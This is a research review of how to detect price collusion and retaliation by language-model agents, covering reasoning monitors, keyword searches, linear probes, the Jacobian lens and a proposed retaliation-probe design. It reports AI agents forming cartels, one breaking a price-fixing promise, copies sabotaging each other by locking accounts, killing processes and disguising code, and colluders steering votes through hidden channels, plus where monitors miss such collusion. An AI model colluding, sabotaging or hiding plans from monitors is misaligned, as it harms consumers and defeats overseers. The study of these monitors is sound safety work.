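GPT-5 had the highest structure score and the second-highest profits. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest profits and one of the lowest structure scores, but its stated intent matched its prices closely. Lee and Park conclude that faithful reasoning and collusive pricing can occur together, so monitoring an agent's reasoning is not a sufficient safeguard.

This is plausible, since an agent can accurately describe a plan to keep prices high. But such an agent should be the easiest kind to catch by reading its reasoning. Lee and Park say that a regulator could recognise coordination in the Claude models' reasoning. The six open models wrote nothing cooperative, and five of them earned less than the Nash profit. A collusive agent is harder to catch if its reasoning looks innocent, or if its plan never appears in the text and would have to be found in its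 activations.

Lee and Park report a rank correlation of −0.30 between profits and structure scores, but the averages in the table give +0.50. With nine models, neither correlation is clearly different from zero. They also calculate the profit index from a Nash profit of 0.183 and a monopoly profit of 0.316, while the standard demand formula gives 0.223 and 0.337. If the simulated firms earned profits according to the standard formula, the index falls to about 0.79 for Sonnet, 0.30 for GPT-5 and 0.08 for Haiku, which is close to the competitive level.

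### How far to trust the estimated causes

Like the price regression, a Granger test can't detect a reaction unless prices move. Lee and Park also ran games with three firms and compared the rivals each agent mentioned with the firms whose past prices helped predict its own. In one representative game, the Sonnet agents mentioned all their rivals, but the test found only one of six possible links, so their reasoning looked mostly unfaithful. However, in the Sonnet price path that Lee and Park show, the agents settled near the monopoly price within 20 rounds and stayed there, which left little price variation to test. GPT-5's prices went through a price war and a recovery, which provided much more variation.

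The test can also find links that don't exist. At the 5% significance level that Lee and Park used, six independent tests have a 26% chance of producing at least one false link. In the two-firm games, they kept a link if either statistical method found it, so the second method could add links but not remove false ones.

They defend the approach by noting that hidden common causes are unlikely in a simulation that records everything the agents see. This is an advantage over market data, but a causal link between two firms' prices may still be ordinary competition.

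The structure score has little to do with threats. The list of possible causes included the risk of a price war, but Lee and Park dropped it from the comparison because the log has no measure of it. They kept the agent's price, the competitor's price, the agent's demand and the agent's profit. These four variables form only six pairs, and three of those pairs link the agent's own price, demand and profit, which the rules of the market connect regardless of how the agent reasons.

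The intent score also does not detect punishment, because an agent that exactly matches its rival's last price counts as neutral whether it is holding a high price or responding to a price cut. A model can have a low divergence even if its words and prices don't agree round by round, because divergence compares only totals. For example, an agent that always matched its rival and used cooperative language in 18% of rounds would have a divergence of about 0.10, the same as Sonnet's.

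### Comparing words with measured reactions

Forcing one agent to cut its price tests how rivals react. Tran and Yu counted the responses that contained "price war" or "retaliat" and compared the counts with the reactions they had measured in copied markets. In the table, the forced cut was 10% for the GPT-5.2 and gpt-oss agents, while for the Qwen3-8B agents it was to the price that maximised the deviator's current profit.

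| Agent | Responses with either term | Reaction per unit of the cut | Best-response baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 46% | 1.01 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.2, short-sighted | 2% | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 5% | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 5% | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| Qwen3-8B with reasoning | 16% | 0.38 | 0.29–0.43 |
| Qwen3-8B, told to punish | 0% | 1.72 | 0.29–0.43 |

GPT-5.2 wrote about price wars or retaliation far more than the other agents and was the only one that retaliated without being instructed to. The open models mentioned price wars or retaliation in up to 16% of responses but did not retaliate. These mentions could be empty threats or signs of deterrence, since a deterred agent would also write about price wars without starting one. If the open models were deterred, they were wrong to expect retaliation, because their rivals were copies of the same model, which did not retaliate.

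The last row shows the risk of relying on keywords. The Qwen3-8B agent instructed to punish reacted more strongly than any other agent in the table but hardly ever used either term, so searching its notes for them would have missed the clearest punisher in the experiment.

GPT-5.2's written rules are better evidence of a reward-punishment strategy than its keyword count. In one plan, the rule for a competitor's price cut was "match exactly; do not undercut", with a five-round cooldown. Another plan's stated aim was "preserving the stable $1.81 focal equilibrium". These plans set out a condition, a response and a purpose, and the agents usually did match the forced cuts. But the agents kept the plans in private files, so they were not threats. A rival could learn of the rule only by cutting its price or by guessing.

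### Price floors and sabotage

Agents that can talk to one another could make threats openly. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game in which three to eight agents paid the same wholesale price and each tried to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by round 3. In round 1, one agent wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate who would serve which part of the market. The agent predicted the effect of a price war but didn't say what it would do to a rival that undercut it. Anthropic reports no breach of the price floors and no punishment.

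The agents still matched one another's prices to the penny without communicating directly, by reading a public list. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but copies of one model often make the same choice independently. In another Anthropic experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their version of a shared program the same name, "mvp-game-loop".

In a separate experiment, Anthropic told three copies of a Claude model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, and didn't tell them about one another. The agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They locked one another's accounts, ran scripts that kept shutting down their rivals' programs, and disguised their own code as another agent's.

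The published excerpts mostly describe ways to win, although this behaviour looks like retaliation. One Mythos Preview agent considered cutting off the others' access, which it called "very aggressive", because the alternative might be an endless fight that made the program unusable. It set no condition that the others could meet to avoid losing access. None of the excerpts contains a threat to another agent. To show retaliation, an analyst would need to check whether agents sabotaged their rivals more after an attack than before one, and whether they left passive rivals alone.

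Some agents later apologised and agreed to a truce. With Mythos 5, this happened in 98% of the 120 runs. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote, "I behaved badly with the cloaked daemon", referring to a hidden background program. The apology came after the sabotage, so it doesn't show why the agent did it.

### Simulated vending businesses

The testing company Andon Labs built Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation in which agents run competing vending machines at the same location. The agents can email one another, trade and send money. Price-fixing is common there. Futurism reports that Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3, and then wrote, "My pricing coordination worked!" According to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Opus 4.8 still joined cartels, but less than its predecessors did.

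*Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* covers five runs in which only Claude Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, but GPT-5.5 never did. Before one deal, Fable 5 wrote, "It's technically collusion, which is risky, but the payoff could be significant". A price log could not have shown that the agent recognised the deal as collusion. In another note, it considered a price-fixing agreement because existing "penny wars" were squeezing both businesses, but the note contains no threat to punish anyone who breaks the agreement.

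In a July 2026 round between GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, one agent broke a pricing agreement. TechFeed reports that the agents knew they were dealing with other AI agents, but not which models, because all three had human pseudonyms. Each bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. According to a TechCrunch account quoted by Reece (2026), Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14 after the others agreed.

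An analyst needs both the emails and the prices to see that Sol broke its promise. The emails alone suggest a successful price-fixing agreement, and an analyst who saw only the prices might not notice that Sol's was one cent lower. Sol gave up less than 2% of its profit per bottle to become the cheapest seller, and it finished the round with the most money, about $7,400. But that balance depended on a whole year of decisions, so it doesn't show whether the others punished the price cut.

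## Reading punishment and collusion from model activations

An agent's text can leave out a plan to retaliate, and Lee and Park found that even accurate reasoning can accompany high prices. Researchers with access to the model can also examine its activations, the numbers it computes while it reads and writes. They might look for signs that the agent expects punishment if it deviates, that it intends to collude, or that it has a rule to retaliate when others deviate. An agent can have any one of these without the others. For example, a deterred agent may only expect punishment, and an agent that joins a price-fixing deal may have no plan to retaliate against a partner that breaks it.

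### Probes and lenses

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, for example, has 48 layers, each of which produces 5,120 numbers per token.

A linear probe turns one such list into a score by multiplying each number by a weight and adding up the results. To find the weights, researchers collect activations from labelled examples, such as colluding and honest agents, and choose the weights that best separate the two groups. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the score measures how far an example lies along it. Researchers usually measure a probe's success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, where 0.5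 is chance and 1 is perfect. A probe learns any difference that separates the examples, even one the researchers did not intend it to detect.

A lens needs no labels. A model has a built-in step that converts its last layer's activations into a score for every token it could write next. The logit lens applies this step to an earlier layer, although earlier layers may encode information differently. The Jacobian lens, which Wes Gurnee and co-authors introduced in 2026, first corrects for the difference with

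J = average of ∂h_final(t′)/∂h(t),

where h(t) is the earlier layer's activation at position t, and h_final(t′) is the last layer's activation at the same or a later position. J measures how a small change in the earlier activation would, on average, change the later ones. Multiplying an activation by J and then applying the built-in step gives a ranked list of words that the model is disposed to say, now or later.

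The list contains only individual words, so a high rank for "punish" may mean that the model expects punishment, plans to punish, or has considered the idea and dropped it.

### What a model expects from its opponent

*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, by Chaipat Tirapongprasert, Rajarshi Das and Parijat Dube, comes closest to measuring whether a model expects punishment. They had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B play 250 prisoner's dilemma games, 50 against each of five scripted opponents. Each game lasted 30 rounds, but the prompt put the chance of another round at only 70% and included the ten most recent rounds.

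After every sentence of the model's reasoning, the researchers asked it two multiple-choice questions: what kind of opponent it faced, and whether it would cooperate. They recorded the probability the model gave to each answer. Because this method prompts the model instead of using trained probes, asking the questions may lead the model to form beliefs it would not otherwise have formed.

The table compares the answers before and after reasoning. The last column comes from the Jacobian lens and gives the average share of the reasoning in which punishment words ranked among the top 20.

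| Opponent | Identified before | Identified after | Best action before | Best action after | Punishment words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 2% | 88% | 27% | 83% | 59.4% |
| Always defect | 91% | 96% | 34% | 94% | 55.8% |
| Random | 0% | 26% | 32% | 87% | 74.2% |
| Grim trigger | 10% | 21% | 41% | 88% | 68.4% |
| Tit-for-tat | 49% | 51% | 71% | 35% | 70.4% |

Reasoning made the model more likely to choose the best action against every opponent except tit-for-tat. When both sides had defected for a while, the model tended to mistake tit-for-tat for a player that always defects, so it kept defecting. Cooperating again would have been better, because with a 70% chance of another round, returning to cooperation earns 7 points on average, while defecting forever earns only 3.3. In 94.6% of the tit-for-tat rounds where the model's final identification was wrong, it had correctly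 identified the strategy earlier in its reasoning. Some wrong answers about grim trigger were unavoidable because neither player had defected yet.

Tirapongprasert and colleagues also examined whether the model's beliefs about its opponent shaped its choices. For all five opponents, changes in belief within a round predicted later changes in the intended action better than the reverse. They then deleted one sentence of the reasoning at a time and measured how much the model's predictions for each later sentence changed. They treated two sentences as linked if the change was at least eight times the average for sentences that far apart. In one round against the unconditional cooperator, deleting the sentence that noted the opponent's steady cooperation changed the model's predictions for the sentences in which it identified the opponent. After identifying the opponent, the model decided to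 defect in as few as five more sentences.

The lens often picked up ideas that the model did not write down. In 70.6% of rounds, words such as "punish", "retaliate" and "vengeance" appeared in the lens lists but nowhere in the written reasoning. The figure for "exploit" and related words was 73.9%. In one round against tit-for-tat, "exploit" appeared in the lists 605 tokens before the model wrote it.

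A search of the written reasoning would have missed these words, but their presence does not show that an opponent uses a punishing strategy. They were most common against the random player, whose moves do not depend on the model's. Any cut-off on these averages that flagged tit-for-tat and grim trigger would also flag the random player. Tirapongprasert and colleagues suggest that the random player's unpredictability prompted thoughts of being punished. If so, the words may still reflect the model's expectation of punishment, even when that expectation is wrong.

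The threshold for counting a part was also low. The researchers divided each round's reasoning into 40 parts and counted a part if a punishment word appeared anywhere in its lists. In a part with 50 tokens, such a word has 1,000 places to appear in each layer, which may be why the share is above half even against a player that never defects. The researchers also didn't test whether suppressing the punishment words inside the model changed its choices, so the words may have had no influence on them.

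### Probes for secret collusion

Research on collusion probes has mostly studied agents that secretly steer a group decision, not agents that fix prices. Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) built a set of such tasks, called NARCBench, in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*. In the main task, four agents discuss a case and vote for one of two options. In half the runs, two agents have a private channel for planning and secret instructions to push the worse option.

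They trained a linear probe to separate colluders from honest agents, then combined the four agents' scores into one score for the group. One method takes the highest score. Another subtracts the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest, so scores of 3.0, 2.6, 0.4 and 0.2 give 2.8 − 0.3 = 2.5.

On the committee tasks, AUROC reached 1.00 for all four models tested, even on subject areas left out of the probe's training. It was nearly as high in blackjack games where one agent told another the card count through coded small talk. Other tasks, such as sabotaging a code review, were harder. On these tasks, with Llama-3.1-70B and a threshold that allowed 1% false alarms, the best method caught only 38% of the colluding groups.

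Rose and colleagues also applied the probes to collusion that nobody had requested, in a task like Cahyono's, where two agents approve each other's work without being able to check it properly. The best of five methods reached an AUROC of 0.73, and three were no better than chance. The agents' text revealed even less, since they wrote about colluding in only 2 of 229 collusive episodes. It is unclear whether they colluded deliberately or just judged the work badly.

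### Instruction or decision

Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, offer an explanation for the near-perfect scores. In NARCBench, every colluder was instructed to collude and no honest agent was, so a probe could succeed just by detecting the instruction. Mohsin and Rahman reused the committee scenarios and added agents that received the same instruction plus a sentence saying they had decided to refuse. A probe trained in the original way could not tell colluders from refusers (AUROC 0.46).

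Mohsin and Rahman then trained a stronger probe whose examples of honest agents included refusers. It separated colluders from refusers perfectly (AUROC 1.00), but the two groups' prompts still differed by the refusal sentence. When they removed the instruction and the private messages and ran the model over the same public messages again, AUROC fell to 0.61. The drop was smaller in three repeat tests, with AUROCs of 0.75 on a code-review task and 0.77 and 0.80 with two larger models.

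To test whether the activations also contain the agent's decision, the researchers gave agents identical prompts and let each one choose whether to join. They trained a decision probe on 674 agents that clearly joined and 560 that refused. All of these agents had the instruction, so the probe could not use its presence to tell the two groups apart. The probe separated the original colluders from the refusers with an AUROC of 0.73 after the instruction was gone.

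Their table of contrasts lists the differences between each pair of groups, apart from what the agents write. A high AUROC can reflect any of those differences. The version below adds the results for both probes.

| Groups compared | What differs | Stronger probe | Decision probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colluders and honest agents | Instruction, goal, decision | – | – |
| Colluders and refusers | Refusal sentence, goal, decision | 1.00 | 0.93 |
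| Colluders and refusers, instruction and private messages removed | Only the agents' own text | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Colluders that acted and colluders that did not | Decision | 0.78 | – |
| Free choosers that joined and free choosers that refused | Decision | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| Agents fine-tuned on colluders' replies and on honest agents' replies | Weights, goal, decision | 0.995 | 0.93 |

No row completely isolates the decision. Free choosers had the same instruction, but their decisions weren't randomly assigned. They might have joined more readily when the evidence against the target option was weak, so the probe could partly be detecting that weakness. Removing the instruction also gives the probe inputs unlike those it was trained on, which could lower its score, although the decision probe's 0.73 shows that some signal remains.

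A detector can also look successful only because it is applied too late. A rule that flags any group with a vote for the colluders' option has an AUROC of 0.990 after the vote but detects nothing before it. A probe for retaliation would have the same problem if researchers read the activations after the agent had cut its price.

The last row of the table covers agents that were not instructed to collude. Mohsin and Rahman fine-tuned some copies of the model on colluders' replies, leaving out the instruction that had produced them, and other copies on honest agents' replies. In a pilot, the copies trained on colluders' replies voted for the target 96% of the time, and the others never did. The probes separated the two groups well, so probes can respond to more than the text of an instruction. They may have detected the collusive goal, or a trace that the colluders' writing style left in the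 weights.

Erasing the stronger probe's direction from colluders' activations as they wrote reduced their success rate from 41% to 26%, while erasing a random direction did not reduce it. The model therefore seems to use this direction when it colludes. Adding the direction to refusers' activations did not make them collude, so the direction is not enough to cause collusion.

The decision probe is still too weak to use as an alarm. Its best version caught 45% of collusion attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate. If one discussion in a thousand contained an attempt, only about 4% of the probe's alarms would be real.

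On another set of episodes in which agents colluded without instruction, the probe did no better than chance (AUROC 0.50). This is the most relevant test for pricing agents that arrive at high prices without being told to. A simple classifier based on word counts reached 0.89 on the same episodes, because the agents discussed the collusion openly.

### Words that colluders share

Molinari and Bettineschi (2026) applied the Jacobian lens to NARCBench in *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space*. The J-space consists of activations that can be built from a small number of lens directions, each of which corresponds to a token. Just before replying, 86 of 100 colluders running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash had a word for misrepresentation, concealment or remorse in their lens lists. With honest instructions, 33 of the same agents did.

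The instructions also differ in this comparison, so the words might only reflect what the colluders had just read. The gap may also be inflated, because Molinari and Bettineschi chose the words from ones that were unusually common in the colluders' lists at that same point. Counting the chosen words in new runs would give a fairer estimate.

The blackjack experiment provides stronger evidence because it changes the activations. A player receives a coded signal about the card count, which can be negative, neutral or hot. The researchers swapped the strengths of the "Negative" and "HOT" directions everywhere except at the last token, where the model gives its answer. With a slightly stronger version of the swap, the player read 57% of negative hands as hot, compared with 2% normally. Swapping random pairs of words had no such effect. The punishment words in the prisoner's dilemma games have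 not been tested this way.

Molinari and Bettineschi also propose a detector that needs no labelled examples of collusion. It scores each pair of agents by how strongly the two share a concept, minus how strongly they share it with the other agents on average. Averaged over four models, its AUROC was 0.92 on the committee tasks, compared with 0.99 for the labelled probes. It fell to 0.52, close to chance, when the agents had different roles, because honest agents with related jobs also share concepts. The detector can't be used in a two-firm market, because there are no other agents to compare the pair with.

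### Looking for a rule to retaliate

No published study seems to have trained a probe to detect a retaliation rule. Sun and Zhang (2026) come closest in *Persona Vectors in Games*. They collected forgiving and unforgiving responses from Qwen 2.5-7B and subtracted the average activation of the unforgiving responses from that of the forgiving ones. This gave them a direction for forgiveness that they could add to the model's activations while it made a choice.

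Adding the direction made the model's answers sound more forgiving to another model that rated them. But the model's choices became less forgiving in some games, including one in which it could pay $5 to make a cheater lose $15. A direction that changes how an agent talks about punishment may therefore have no effect, or the opposite effect, on whether it punishes.

Sun and Zhang built a separate activation direction for expecting forgiveness from others, and it shifted the model's predictions about other players more than the direction for the model's own forgiveness did. The model therefore seems to represent its own conduct partly separately from its expectations of others, which is a reason to use separate probes for punishing and deterred agents. But each game involved only one decision, sometimes with a described history, and a general tendency to forgive is different from a rule for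 responding to a particular deviation.

A model's activations can also encode an opponent's defection without changing the model's move. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) gave Llama-3-8B 100 prisoner's dilemma prompts. In half of them, both players had repeatedly defected, and in the other half, the opponent had repeatedly cooperated. A probe identified the type of history with 100% accuracy at every layer, which is unsurprising because the two types were completely different. Yet the model's preferred answer was to defect in all 100 prompts.

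The names of the moves can also mislead a probe. Three larger models cooperated in every round when the prompt asked directly for a choice between "Cooperate" and "Defect", but no longer did so consistently when the labels were neutral. The choice of layer matters too. In Llama-3-8B, a logit lens gave cooperation a probability of 95% near the end of the network, but the last layer reduced it to 39%, so a researcher who read only the earlier layer would have predicted the wrong move.

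Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also found a direction that controls whether the model cooperates or defects. Fixing its strength at one position in one layer could move the model from certain defection to near-certain cooperation. This direction controls cooperation in general, whereas an intervention on a retaliation rule should change the agent's behaviour only after someone has deviated.

Researchers who build their own pricing agents can avoid probes by limiting the agents' inputs. In *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms*, Banerjee (2026) trained neural networks in the standard pricing game. Each network received only its own price level, its rival's price level, the direction of the rival's latest price movement and how long that movement had lasted. There are only 375 possible combinations of these inputs, so an analyst could try them all and write out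 the network's complete rule, as with a Q-learning table.

Banerjee forced the rival's price down or up for five periods and concluded that the agents punish cuts and accommodate rises. The agents charged supracompetitive prices, but the size of their reactions doesn't show that they punished cuts. By the end of a 16-cent cut the agent had lowered its price by 5.7 cents, and by the end of a 24-cent cut by 7.4 cents. Starting from the average price of 1.65, a firm that only maximised current profit would have cut its price more, by about 7 and 10 cents. It would also have followed a rival's price rise.

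### Designing a retaliation probe

A valid test of a probe would compare agents already known to enforce a high price with agents that only maximise current profit. Forcing price cuts in copies of the market can show which agents enforce the high price. Both groups need the same prompt, with no mention of punishment, so that the probe can't succeed by detecting an instruction. The difference in behaviour would then have to come from training.

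Each group needs several independently trained agents, some of them held out of the probe's training. With only one agent of each kind, the probe could learn to tell the two sets of weights apart instead of detecting punishment, and thousands more rounds of play from the same two agents would not expose the mistake. If five new punishers all scored higher than five new best responders, the probability of that happening by chance would be 1 in 252.

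The researchers would then give every agent two histories that are identical except that the rival cuts its price in the last period of one. They would read the activations before the agent writes anything. The pattern of scores depends on what the probe has learned to detect:

| What the probe detects | Punisher, no cut | Punisher, after a cut | Best responder, no cut | Best responder, after a cut |
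|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rival's price cut | Low | High | Low | High |
| A coming price reduction of any kind | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| Coming punishment | Low | High | Low | Low |
| A rule to punish | High | High | Low | Low |
| Some other trace of training | High | High | Low | Low |

A probe that detects imminent punishment would add little to a price log, since the agent's next prices would show its response. A probe would be more useful if it scored punishers highly before anyone cut prices, when the log looks the same for them as for agents that hold the same price out of habit.

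The researchers could separate punishment from other price reductions by comparing punishers with best responders that lower their prices by the same amount. For example, a punisher that matches a rival's 10-cent cut lowers its price by 10 cents, and so does a best responder facing a cut of about 25 cents. The comparison group should also include deterred agents, because a probe that flags them has probably learned to detect the expectation of punishment.

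The last two rows of the table have the same pattern, so the test also needs a new game. In a market where firms choose how much to produce, a firm punishes a rival by choosing a higher number instead of a lower one. A probe that has only learned to associate punishers with low prices should fail there. The alarm threshold would probably need resetting, since Mohsin and Rahman found that a threshold set for 1% false alarms produced false alarm rates of 2.5% and 4% when they moved their probe between tasks.

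Finally, the researchers would erase the probe's direction from the punishers' activations and force another price cut. If the punishers use that direction to apply the punishment rule, their response should shrink to the best-response baseline. Erasing a random direction should not change the response. Erasing the probe's direction should leave the agents' usual prices unchanged at first, because a rival cannot discover that the threat is gone until it cuts its price.
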